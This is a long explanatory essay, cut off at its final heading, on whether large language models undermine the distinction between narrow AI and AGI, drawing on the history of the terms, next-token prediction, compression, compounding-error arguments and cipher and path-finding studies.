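# Whether large language models broke the distinction between narrow and general AI

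## What narrow AI and AGI meant before ChatGPT

Popular accounts of artificial intelligence (AI) sort it into three kinds. Narrow AI is competent at a specific set of tasks, and this competence does not carry over when the task or context changes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is competent across a wide range of tasks. People usually compare that range with a human's, but they have never agreed on a threshold. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Built In's *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence*, a typical guide for general readers, divides "all AI" by capability into these three types, and company and university glossaries often do the same.

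Large language models made it difficult to sort AI systems into narrow and general. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token of text (a word or part of a word) and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. It will attempt to draft a contract, write code or explain a joke, and it often does these things well. Yet IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, still online in 2026, describes narrow AI as the only type that exists and classifies ChatGPT as narrow because it is "limited to the single task of text-based chat".

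That reason is weak even by IBM's own account of the product. *What is ChatGPT?* (Belcic and Stryker), also written for IBM, describes a system that generates images and holds audio conversations. "Chat" was also always an odd name for a task, because it describes how the work arrives. A solicitor who deals with clients by letter does more than write letters. Another IBM page, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024; updated July 2026), reaches nearly the same verdict more carefully, applying the term narrow AI to "nearly all current AI".

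Sources differ on whether ChatGPT is narrow AI. UNLV's *What is AI?*, a university page that adapts IBM's categories, lists it as narrow AI alongside Siri and Alexa. Kennesaw State University's *Important Types of AI* treats generative AI, the family that includes ChatGPT, as a separate type from narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes chat systems in that category and excludes "narrow systems such as self-driving cars". Neither document thereby claims that chatbots are AGI. But since some sources classify ChatGPT as narrow AI and others put it in a contrasting category, they must be using at least one of the terms in more than one sense.

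### Where the words came from

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, the physicist Mark Gubrud (1997) used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for a less controversial title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. Readers first saw the phrase in a chapter of the book, *Essentials of general intelligence*, which Voss (2002)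 put online that August. The hardcover came out on 30 November 2006 with a 2007 copyright, although Goertzel dates the book to 2005 in both his recollection and *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023).

Goertzel (2007) believed that he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, used it for programs that show intelligence "in one or another specialized area", such as chess, medical diagnosis, car driving, algebra or theorem-proving. They estimated that this covered the vast bulk of the field, so "narrow" began, more or less, as the AGI researchers' name for other researchers' work in AI.

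In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says "AGI" became popular as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, by people who thought the field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that split her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time. Neither account suggests that anyone designed "narrow AI" and "AGI" to measure AI systems, so it may be unfair to criticize them as poor measures.

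### Goertzel's lists and the reprogramming test

The fullest statement of the contrast comes from Goertzel's 2023 paper. He concedes that AGI has no broadly accepted precise definition and offers several related meanings instead. One is simply having roughly the general intelligence that humans have. He sets that one aside for separate treatment and builds his own usage on the other three. A general system, in this sense,

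- displays intelligence that no highly specific set of tasks confines;
- generalises what it has learned, including to contexts qualitatively very different from those it has seen;
- takes a broad view, and interprets the task at hand flexibly in the light of the wider world.

Goertzel describes narrow AI as the opposite of AGI on each point. Its intelligence is limited to a specific set of tasks, and it neither generalises to very different contexts nor interprets those tasks flexibly. He adds that no real system, humans included, could be general without limit. People are far better at some kinds of problem than at others, and he expects any real AGI to mix generality and specialisation in its own way. On this view generality comes in degrees, which already fits poorly with treating narrow and general AI as separate categories.

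The lists rest on a practical test of how well a system handles change. Goertzel writes that if someone changes a narrow system's context or instructions "a little bit", a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure it to make it work as well as before.

The programmers of an older chess engine wrote the rules of movement into its code, along with a routine that searches many moves ahead and a formula that scores the positions it finds. If the rules changed so that a pawn could also step sideways, a club player could hear the new rule in one sentence and start playing, clumsily at first. The engine can't take in that sentence, so someone would have to rewrite the code that generates legal moves. They would probably have to adjust the scoring formula too, because its values for pawns are based on pawns only moving forward.

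A speech transcriber is a less obvious case. Its developers train it on many hours of recordings and their written transcripts, and it generalises to voices and sentences that were not in the training data. But a program that only transcribes can't write the minutes of a meeting or note which speakers sounded angry, and the user has no way to give it such a request. To get the minutes, developers must collect new examples and train it again, or attach a second program. IBM describes the first version of Siri, from 2011, similarly. Apple had trained it on a set of highly specific statements and requests, and people had to step in to extend its range. Voss had made the same complaint in 2002 about systems that learn everything in one batch, many of which could not adapt beyond their initial training set "without reprogramming or retraining".

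A chatbot's user can change the task by typing another sentence, without anyone changing the code. On a plain reading of the test, then, ChatGPT is not narrow, at least over the enormous range of changes that ordinary users make. Goertzel still calls it narrow because he thinks its range, however wide, is fixed by what the training data exemplify (his term is closed-scope AI). Whether he is right depends on how large a change counts as "a little bit", which nobody needed to settle in 2002.

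### Five properties in one bundle

There was no need because the word "general" was covering at least five different properties, and the machines of the day lacked nearly all of them. Different authors had put the weight in different places:

- Breadth is the number and variety of tasks a system can do at all. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, define AGI by breadth alone, as AI that can "reason across a wide range of domains".
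- Level is how well a system does a task, usually with people as the yardstick. Gubrud's systems had to rival or surpass the human brain, and superintelligence is chiefly a claim about level.
- Transfer is using what was learned in one setting to succeed in a different one. It is the second item in Goertzel's list, and it is central to IBM's definition of AGI.
- Continued learning is acquiring new knowledge and skills from experience while in use. Voss thought this the mark of general intelligence, and explicitly ranked it above having a lot of knowledge and skills already.
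- Autonomy is pursuing a goal without a person directing each step. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that "controls itself autonomously", with its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

Even one author's definitions can vary. The opening chapter of the 2006 book lists five abilities, including learning from the environment and from teachers, and getting better at novel types of problem with experience. Goertzel's three-item list of 2023 includes neither continued learning nor autonomy. He may not have changed his mind, since he still counts learning among the traits that usually accompany general intelligence. But testing a system against the 2023 list could give a different result from testing it against the 2006 list.

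The properties can also occur separately, and some examples existed well before chatbots. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human scientist. Bergmann and Downie call such systems arguably "a narrow version of superhuman intelligence", because they perform at a very high level but have almost no breadth. A dog is nearly the opposite. It learns throughout its life and acts on its own, and Voss placed it partway along his scale of generality, though it would fall far short of Gubrud's definition. These cases caused no confusion about the distinction between narrow and general AI, because nobody would have called a chess machine general and dogs are not software.

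Deployed software counted as narrow whichever property one used to define general intelligence. A chess engine performed at a high level, but only in one game. A transcription program could generalise to some extent, but only within one function. Neither had breadth, learned new kinds of work through experience, or undertook projects on its own. People had all five properties to a fair degree, so being like a person and being like a program seemed to be opposite ends of a single scale.

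Descriptions from those years consistently treat AI systems as narrow. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) introduced the language model GPT-2 in a paper that described current systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists", brittle when the data or the task changed slightly. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most AI research and development dealt with narrow AI. In the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, Shadbolt (2022), in *From So Simple a Beginning*, still found "singular task-achieving architectures". Goertzel says that until very recently no serious researcher had claimed that any system in practical use was more than narrow AI. This is good evidence that people agreed the systems were narrow, but very little evidence that they agreed on a criterion for narrowness, because they had not needed one to classify the products then on the market.

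### How developers build a chatbot

A chatbot does force the choice, partly because of how developers build it. They work in four stages, although companies differ in the details and often blend the stages.

The longest stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a vast amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and split it into tokens. They give the network a stretch of text and have it predict the next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to make the correct token more likely, and this repeats across trillions of tokens. Developers don't specify a list of tasks at this stage. The text contains contracts, jokes, programs, translations and worked arithmetic problems, and predicting it better requires learning something about each. The result, called a base model, continues documents. If given a question, it may answer,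 or it may add four more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to respond to requests. People write sample requests and good replies, sometimes with the help of other models, and developers train the model further on these examples. The examples contain little text compared with the pretraining data. They mostly shape how the model uses what it has already learned, so it can often follow kinds of requests that weren't in the examples.

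The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For matters of taste or helpfulness, the scores usually come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check of whether the answer matches the expected one or the code runs. Developers use this stage to train models to work through a problem at length before answering and to carry out tasks that take many steps.

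Finally, developers put the model inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The model itself only takes in and produces tokens. When it produces a request in an agreed format, say for a web search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then continues, perhaps with another request. By repeating this process enough times, the chatbot can book a journey or repair a program across dozens of files.

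This process does not produce the five properties together. Breadth comes mostly from pretraining, while much of the autonomy comes from reinforcement learning and the harness. Developers can add or remove much of that autonomy without changing the model. Continued learning is largely missing from the standard recipe because the network's internal numbers usually stay fixed once the model is in use. What a user teaches the model lasts for the conversation, or for as long as the harness keeps notes. The most disputed question is how much transfer the process produces.

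The transcriber also differs from a language model in that its developers chose the task first and then collected data to suit it. In pretraining, developers specify only the task of predicting the next token, and the contracts and jokes come with the text. Bergmann and Downie see this as a reason for caution about generality. GPT-4, the OpenAI model they use as their example, can appear to pick up "new" tasks, but they consider it still limited to functions adjacent to predicting the next word.

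## Whether predicting the next word is a narrow task

Bergmann and Downie's caution about GPT-4 is a mild form of an argument that people often put more bluntly: a chatbot only predicts the next word, so it is narrow AI. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Developers train a language model on one task, predicting the next token.
2. A system that developers train on one task is narrow.
3. So a language model is narrow.

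The first premise is true of pretraining but describes the models of 2025 and 2026 much less accurately. The second premise is weaker because it uses "narrow" in two senses. A training objective is narrow if it scores one kind of output in one way, whereas calling a system narrow is a claim about its competence. The premise gives no reason to conclude that a system trained on a narrow objective will have narrow competence.

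For a long time, developers who trained a program on one task got a narrow program, so nobody needed a reason to assume that a narrow objective produces one. But the training examples also came from a single activity, such as transcription, so the narrow data could explain the result just as well as the narrow objective could. Pretraining separates the two explanations because it combines one objective with very varied data.

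Pei Wang, one of the researchers who gathered under the AGI label about twenty years ago, defends a more careful version. In *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, he argues that a language model's primary goal is "to speak like a person", whereas an intelligent system uses language to get something done. He also warns against confusing a general-purpose technology with a general-purpose system. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is a general-purpose technology that has produced programs for Go, image classification and translation, but each program typically does only one of these things. The warning is fair for deep learning as a whole, but it doesn't obviously apply to a chatbot, where a single trained network translates, writes code and drafts contracts.

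### What the training loss measures

At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is a number that measures how badly it did on the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network assigned to it given all the tokens before it. With base-2 logarithms, the total is measured in bits. A token assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit, one at 0.25 adds 2 bits, and one at 0.01 adds about 6.6. Suppose the text is "black coffee please" and the network has already processed "black". If it assigns 0.25 to "coffee" and then 0.5 to "please", the two words add 3 bits, the same as a single token with their joint probability, 1/8. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the total.

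The formula doesn't mention any subject matter, so what a network must learn in order to lower the loss depends on the text:

- After "The French word for cheese is", a network that has learned some French vocabulary can give "fromage" a high probability. Here the prediction problem is a translation problem.
- After "351 times 373 is", the right continuation is 130923. A network that knows only that a six-digit number is coming would have to spread its probability over 900,000 candidates, at a cost of nearly 20 bits. One that can multiply pays almost nothing.
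- A detective story might end with "The murderer was" and a name. If there are six suspects and the network is guessing, the name costs about 2.6 bits. If it has followed the clues and is 95% sure, the name costs 0.07.

Some people call next-token prediction a meta-task because, to do it well, a network has to recognise which task the text presents and then do that task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) write in *Embers of Autoregression* that virtually any task can be framed as a query in language.

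If a task can be written as a prediction problem, learning it would lower the loss, but training won't necessarily teach it. If the detective story runs to 100,000 tokens, with an average loss of 3 bits per token, the total loss is 300,000 bits. Solving the murder would reduce that by about 2.5 bits, far less than a network could gain by predicting commas slightly better.

There is some evidence that most of the loss comes from tokens like commas. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. A model's performance on other tasks correlated very closely with how well it predicted those tokens, and hardly at all with how well it predicted the rest. So two networks could have similar average losses but quite different abilities.

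We can infer very little about how general a system is just from knowing that it predicts the next word. A phone keyboard does this too, and nobody thinks it is an early AGI. To judge how general a language model is, we have to look at what the trained network can do.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 GPT-2 paper, described existing AI systems as "narrow experts" and proposed language modelling as a way to build more general ones. "Unsupervised" here means that nobody had labelled the training text by task. Radford and colleagues reasoned that web pages already contain translations, summaries and answered questions, so a large enough model trained to predict the next word should learn some of these tasks. To get a summary, they gave GPT-2 an article followed by "TL;DR:", which web users write before a short version.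 The summaries were poor, and Radford and colleagues conceded that performance without task-specific training was still far from usable in practice. But a single network was attempting several tasks that no one had specifically trained it to do.

OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its best-known result was few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples of a task into the prompt and the model completes the next one. Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that scaling up models cannot by itself produce AGI, but still credits GPT-3 with few-shot learning.

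This ability is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt uses an invented rule called "blip": blip 4 6 is 11, blip 2 3 is 6, blip 5 5 is what? A reader who sees that blip adds the two numbers and then adds one will answer 11. A model that does the same has learned the rule from examples in the text it is continuing, without any change to its parameters.

Prediction training could plausibly produce this ability, because glossaries, exercise sheets and tables all set up a pattern in their first few lines and then repeat it. A network that picks up the pattern early will predict the later lines more accurately, so learning from the context lowers the loss. Learning from the context also lets a user change a chatbot's task by typing a sentence, which is the main reason chatbots do well on the plain reading of Goertzel's reprogramming test.

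### Prediction and compression

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives a more formal reason to doubt that prediction must be a narrow skill. It starts from an old result in information theory that a good predictor is also a good file compressor, and vice versa.

Arithmetic coding links prediction to compression. It divides the numbers between 0 and 1 among the possible first tokens, giving each token a share equal to its predicted probability. It then keeps the share that belongs to the actual first token, divides that among the possible second tokens, and so on. In the coffee example, "coffee" leaves an interval a quarter of the original size and "please" halves it, which leaves an eighth. Identifying an interval that small takes about 3 bits, the same as the loss. Anyone who has the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly.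 Lowering the loss and shortening the compressed file are therefore the same goal, and Delétang and colleagues conclude that current language models train on a "maximum-compression objective".

In the theoretical limit, next-word prediction is an extremely general task. The ideal compressor corresponds to the Solomonoff predictor, which combines the predictions of every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. It would eventually predict any sequence that a program can generate. No real network comes close to this, so the ideal case shows only that the objective itself doesn't limit how general a model can become.

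We can learn more about real networks from the experiments. Delétang and colleagues took Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on web pages, books and code, and used it to compress other kinds of data. The test sets included a gigabyte of greyscale image patches, each 32 by 64 pixels, and a gigabyte of recorded English speech in 2,048-byte pieces. According to the abstract, Chinchilla shrank the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. The results table in the same version of the paper gives 48.0% and 21.0%, so the exact figures are uncertain. By either set of figures, Chinchilla compressed the data more than the specialised formats did, PNG for images (58.5%) and FLAC for audio (30.3%).

 

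Counting the model itself as part of the compressed file would make that file far larger than the original, because Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes and the test data only one. The result still bears on the question of narrowness because Chinchilla had trained primarily on text. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that this text included some encoded images or recordings. Chinchilla apparently learned the regularities of each image patch or audio clip in context, from the bytes it had already read. The compression rate also improved as each sequence went on, with no further training.

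In the same tests, much smaller networks, with 200,000 to 3.2 million parameters and trained only on Wikipedia, compressed further Wikipedia text well, to between 17% and 31% of its size. But their "compressed" image and speech files were larger than the originals, in some cases more than twice as large. Since the same training objective produced both these narrow networks and the much broader Chinchilla, this is close to a direct counterexample to the second premise. The comparison can't show whether the size of the network or the variety of its data made the difference, because both changed at once.

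The numbers are limited evidence of understanding, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and a predictor can exploit that without recognising what a picture shows. When Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla complete the missing half of an image, row by row, the result was incoherent, although less noisy than the output of the ordinary compressor gzip. The completions also got worse the further they ran, as small errors accumulated.

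### LeCun's compounding errors

The best-known argument against this whole type of model starts from that last observation. Yann LeCun has made it since at least 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it generates each token from the ones before it, including those it has just produced. Suppose every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ.

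With e = 0.01, that gives a probability of about 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.007 at 500. Halving e through better training only doubles the length at which the model reaches a given level of reliability, and as long as e is above zero, the probability still approaches zero as the text gets longer. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

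The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the argument assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never recovers from an error. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), which discusses an interview he gave in 2024.

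I think the assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, as before, but that a model on the wrong track gets back with probability 0.1, a rate I invented for illustration. The chance that it is on the right track then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91, however long the answer gets. Without recovery, the chance at 500 tokens is about 0.007. Miranda proposes fitting a model of this kind to the performance of real systems with a checker attached, but reports no results yet.

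A language model can respond to an early error by writing "that's wrong, the sign should be negative" and continuing from there. The answer has still failed if every token has to be right, but it may succeed if only the final result has to be, and for a long calculation that is usually what the user wants. Some recent papers assume that models can't recover in this way. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures success in a way that prevents later tokens from undoing an earlier error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) proposes an added correction mechanism and describes an early error as something the model cannot roll back by itself, which is true in the sense that a standard model cannot delete a token it has produced.

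In the 2023 discussion collected in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, the writer Gwern replied that models that reason step by step sometimes notice a wrong answer and revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Another participant objected that this doesn't solve the deeper problem. If a model's habits differ even slightly from those of human writers, the probability of its text as a piece of human writing falls exponentially with length, and the model ends up working from a kind of text it never saw in training. The objection is mathematically sound, but an improbable text isn't necessarily a bad one. The post's author answered that imitating a person well would mean producing a new individual, not an exact clone who lives the same life.

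Pointing out that errors aren't independent is only a partial reply, because dependence could also make errors more frequent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each past error raises the chance of the next. With a base error rate of 0.01 and a small context effect, also 0.01, the error rate at the hundredth step would be nearly 0.027. The model is qualitative, and no one has fitted it to data.

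Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the assumption of a constant error rate instead. They suggest that a small number of key tokens carry most of the risk, and that the rest become nearly error-free as context builds up. If an answer of 500 tokens has 45 key tokens, each with an error rate of 0.01, and the others never fail, the chance of success is about 0.64, compared with 0.007 if all 500 tokens had that error rate. They also make the bolder claim that the decay stops being exponential, which requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the length of the text. They offer this slower growth as a hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile with their description of the share of key tokens as small and stable, because a stable share would leave the decay exponential, only at a lower rate. They synthesize other people's findings and have not fitted their model to any benchmark.

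Whichever side is right, the argument is about how long a model's output can get before errors build up, which doesn't determine the range of tasks it can do. A model that could answer questions on any subject, but only for fifty tokens before becoming incoherent, would be unreliable at long tasks and still very broad. Compounding errors would limit its level of performance, and certainly its autonomy, but they wouldn't restrict it to one task.

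### A simple task that prediction training failed to teach

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that LeCun overlooks a worse problem, which is that training may fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place. His argument assumes that training has produced a nearly accurate predictor whose small mistakes add up. If so, software that checks each step and backtracks could fix much of the damage.

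Predicting one token at a time does not in itself limit what text a model can produce. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. So for any way of producing text, including careful planning, some next-token predictor would produce the same text. This does not show that training will find that predictor.

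The test uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, along with the centre and the end point of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. For example, if the arms are 4–9–1–3, 4–8–2–7 and 4–5–10–6, the path from 4 to 7 is 4, 8, 2, 7. A person would start at 7 and trace the links backwards, because each point on an arm has only one neighbour nearer the centre.

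The trouble comes from a feature of ordinary pretraining called teacher-forcing. When the model is learning to predict a token, it is given the correct earlier tokens rather than its own guesses. To predict the 2, it is given the path up to 8 and only has to find the link from 8 in the list. The same shortcut works for the 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its handler. Only the first step, the 8, requires looking ahead. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the rest of the path no longer helps it work out that step.

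The researchers trained several models on 200,000 of these graphs, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The models fitted their training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking an arm at random, scoring about 50% with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers forced a model onto a randomly chosen arm, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there. Even small models learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre.

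Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but found results that complicate the explanation. He trained a model to predict only the first step, so it had no path to use as a shortcut, and it still failed. But when he kept the links of each arm together in the list and put the question before the graph, his model learned the task with ordinary teacher-forcing in all eleven trials, with two to five arms. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from how the task presents the graph, rather than from next-token prediction itself.

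The models tested were small or old, and the puzzle was artificial, so the result may not extend to chatbots. Bachmann and Nagarajan tentatively extend it to fiction, where a writer usually has to settle on the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. They conjecture that a model trained to predict the next word would learn to resolve plots from what is already on the page but never learn to plan them, so its own stories would have arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. They admit this would be hard to test.

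Still, the path experiment is good evidence that some tasks are easy to write as next-token prediction but aren't learned by training on it, even with plenty of examples. This weakens the argument that language models are general because a perfect predictor could do everything. It gives little support to the argument that they are narrow. One failed task doesn't make a system narrow, and the remedy here was to let the model write the steps in a more convenient order, which later reasoning models can do before they answer.

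### Ciphers and the traces of prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* argues that the failures of language models follow a pattern that can be traced to their training objective. McCoy and colleagues identified next-word prediction on internet text as the problem that had shaped the models. From this they predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

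A shift cipher encodes a message by moving every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and decoding moves them back. The rule is the same whatever the message says. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, made less likely versions by swapping in unexpected words, and made very unlikely ones by scrambling the word order. GPT-4 decoded a shift of 13 correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

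A model that is slightly unsure how to decode a message will lean towards whichever sentence sounds more plausible, which can produce strange mistakes. When GPT-4 was given the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter shifted by 12 places, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly from a shift of 13, which people use on internet forums to hide spoilers and which is over 100 times more common in online text.

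Other tasks in the study showed similar gaps:

| Task given to GPT-4 | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is unlikely |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% for the usual version | 23% for a rare version |

GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead.

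These results support a complaint of Wang's. He had argued that real logical reasoning doesn't depend on what the statements are about, and that ChatGPT's reasoning did, because it was better where there was more training data. They also bear on the reprogramming test. Changing a shift from 13 to 12 is surely changing the instructions "a little bit", and a person who could decode one would be able to decode the other. On transfer, then, GPT-4 looked a good deal worse than its breadth would suggest. (Whether this makes language models mere statistical approximations of intelligence is a further dispute.)

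McCoy and colleagues say that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. They mostly used plain prompts, though they knew that more elaborate ones would get higher scores. They also make a useful comparison with human evolution. The human body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and biologists have blamed this for our bad backs. Back pain is a trace of that earlier purpose, but it doesn't show that people can only walk on all fours. In the same way, a model's mistakes can show where its abilities came from without showing that it has only one ability.

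### Training on solved problems

The argument so far has been about the second premise, but reinforcement learning has since weakened the first. In pretraining, the target is always the next token in an existing text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers instead trains the model to increase its expected reward, such as the proportion of its attempts that end in the right answer. No existing text serves as the target, and two different solutions get the same reward if both are correct.

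A model trained this way still outputs one token at a time, but "predicts" is now partly a figure of speech, because there may be no text whose next token it is predicting. OpenAI released o1, an early model of this type, in preview in September 2024. The company has not published the details, but *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) judges that o1's reasoning probably relies on maximising reward and not solely on minimising prediction error.

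Reinforcement learning also answers part of the case against autoregressive models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) compares compounding errors in language models to those of a self-driving car that has learned only by imitation. Once the car drifts slightly, it is in a position that no good driver was ever in, so it has no examples of how to get back. One participant in the 2023 discussion of LeCun's argument thought that fixing this in language models would take an enormous collection of their mistakes, each with a human correction, and that nobody was likely ever to make one. Reinforcement learning partly removes the need for such a collection, because the model works from its own earlier tokens, including mistakes, and attempts that recover from a mistake are rewarded. This works best where a program can check the answer, so it helps much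 less with drafting a contract than with writing a proof.

A defender of the original argument could say instead that developers train language models *mostly* on prediction. That may well be true, and McCoy and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 about instruction tuning, which is far shorter than pretraining. But this is a weaker argument that the models are narrow, and it needs evidence that pretraining still determines what they can do.

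In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study with o1-preview. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on the rare versions of tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first (99.9% against 100%). But its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On the cipher task, it ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

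For o1-preview, the gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, partly because the tasks had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", the model did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, and on some rare tasks it needed far more tokens to reach the same accuracy as on common ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning can reduce a model's sensitivity to probability but might not remove it.

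They tested one model, now two years old, so the size of the effect in 2026 models is an open question. As a remedy, they suggest giving models a component that involves no probabilities, such as a tool for running code. Many chatbots now have such a tool. A model that writes a correct program to shift the letters back will decode an unlikely sentence as accurately as a likely one.

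## Breadth of tasks and the 2023 claim that AGI had arrived

A model that decodes likely sentences but garbles unlikely ones is still doing the task, though badly. Some researchers and writers think this is enough to count toward generality, because they take "general" to mean breadth and treat how well a system does each task as a separate matter. If they are right about the word, language models became general several years ago.

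In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former Google director of research then at Stanford, made this case in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They wrote that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude already had the most important parts of AGI, and that people would recognise these models decades later as its first true examples. They also admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes.

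### Five kinds of breadth

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count five ways in which the models are general:

- Topics: the training text covers anything people have written about online.
- Tasks: the models answer questions, summarise, translate, transcribe speech, write stories, handle customer support and call on other services to take actions.
- Modalities: the most popular models work with text and images, and some also handle audio, video or signals from a robot's sensors.
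- Languages: large models converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between pairs for which they have seen no example translations.
- Instructability: a user can set a new task by describing it or by giving a few examples. One of theirs is to list "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take".

The first four items could also describe a bundle of narrow programs. A phone with a thousand apps covers many topics and tasks, and nobody thinks it is an AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig address this by calling a system narrow if it performs a single or predetermined set of tasks. They think training one network on many tasks doesn't change this, because engineers still chose the tasks. Their argument therefore depends mostly on instructability. They say in-context learning extends a model's range from what it saw in training to "anything that can be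 described".

That is a fair account of what a model will attempt, but not of what it will get right, as GPT-4's trouble with ciphers showed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say the models perform "competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that someone can put the task in words and measure the result. Even their argument therefore depends on how well the models perform as well as on the breadth of tasks.

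Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, to argue that a system can be general despite its flaws. ENIAC could follow sequences, loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose in a way that predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer were not. Later computers are far faster and more reliable and have far more memory, but people still recognise ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect later AI models to improve similarly on those of 2023.

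The comparison is useful because it separates being general from being good, but it is weaker as evidence that language models have become general in the same way. A machine with loops and conditional instructions can provably carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. Nobody has a comparable proof about what a chatbot can learn from its prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite a result that neural networks, stacked in the right way, can reproduce any given computer program. But training may not find such a network, just as it may not find the ideal next-token predictor.

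They also say that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, "a whole other project". But avoiding some of these flaws doesn't take superintelligence. A pocket calculator does arithmetic correctly, and most adults don't invent court cases. A system with roughly the failings of a competent person would fall somewhere in the wide gap between a model with the flaws of 2023 and a model with none.

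Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offer four explanations of why most commentators wouldn't say "AGI":

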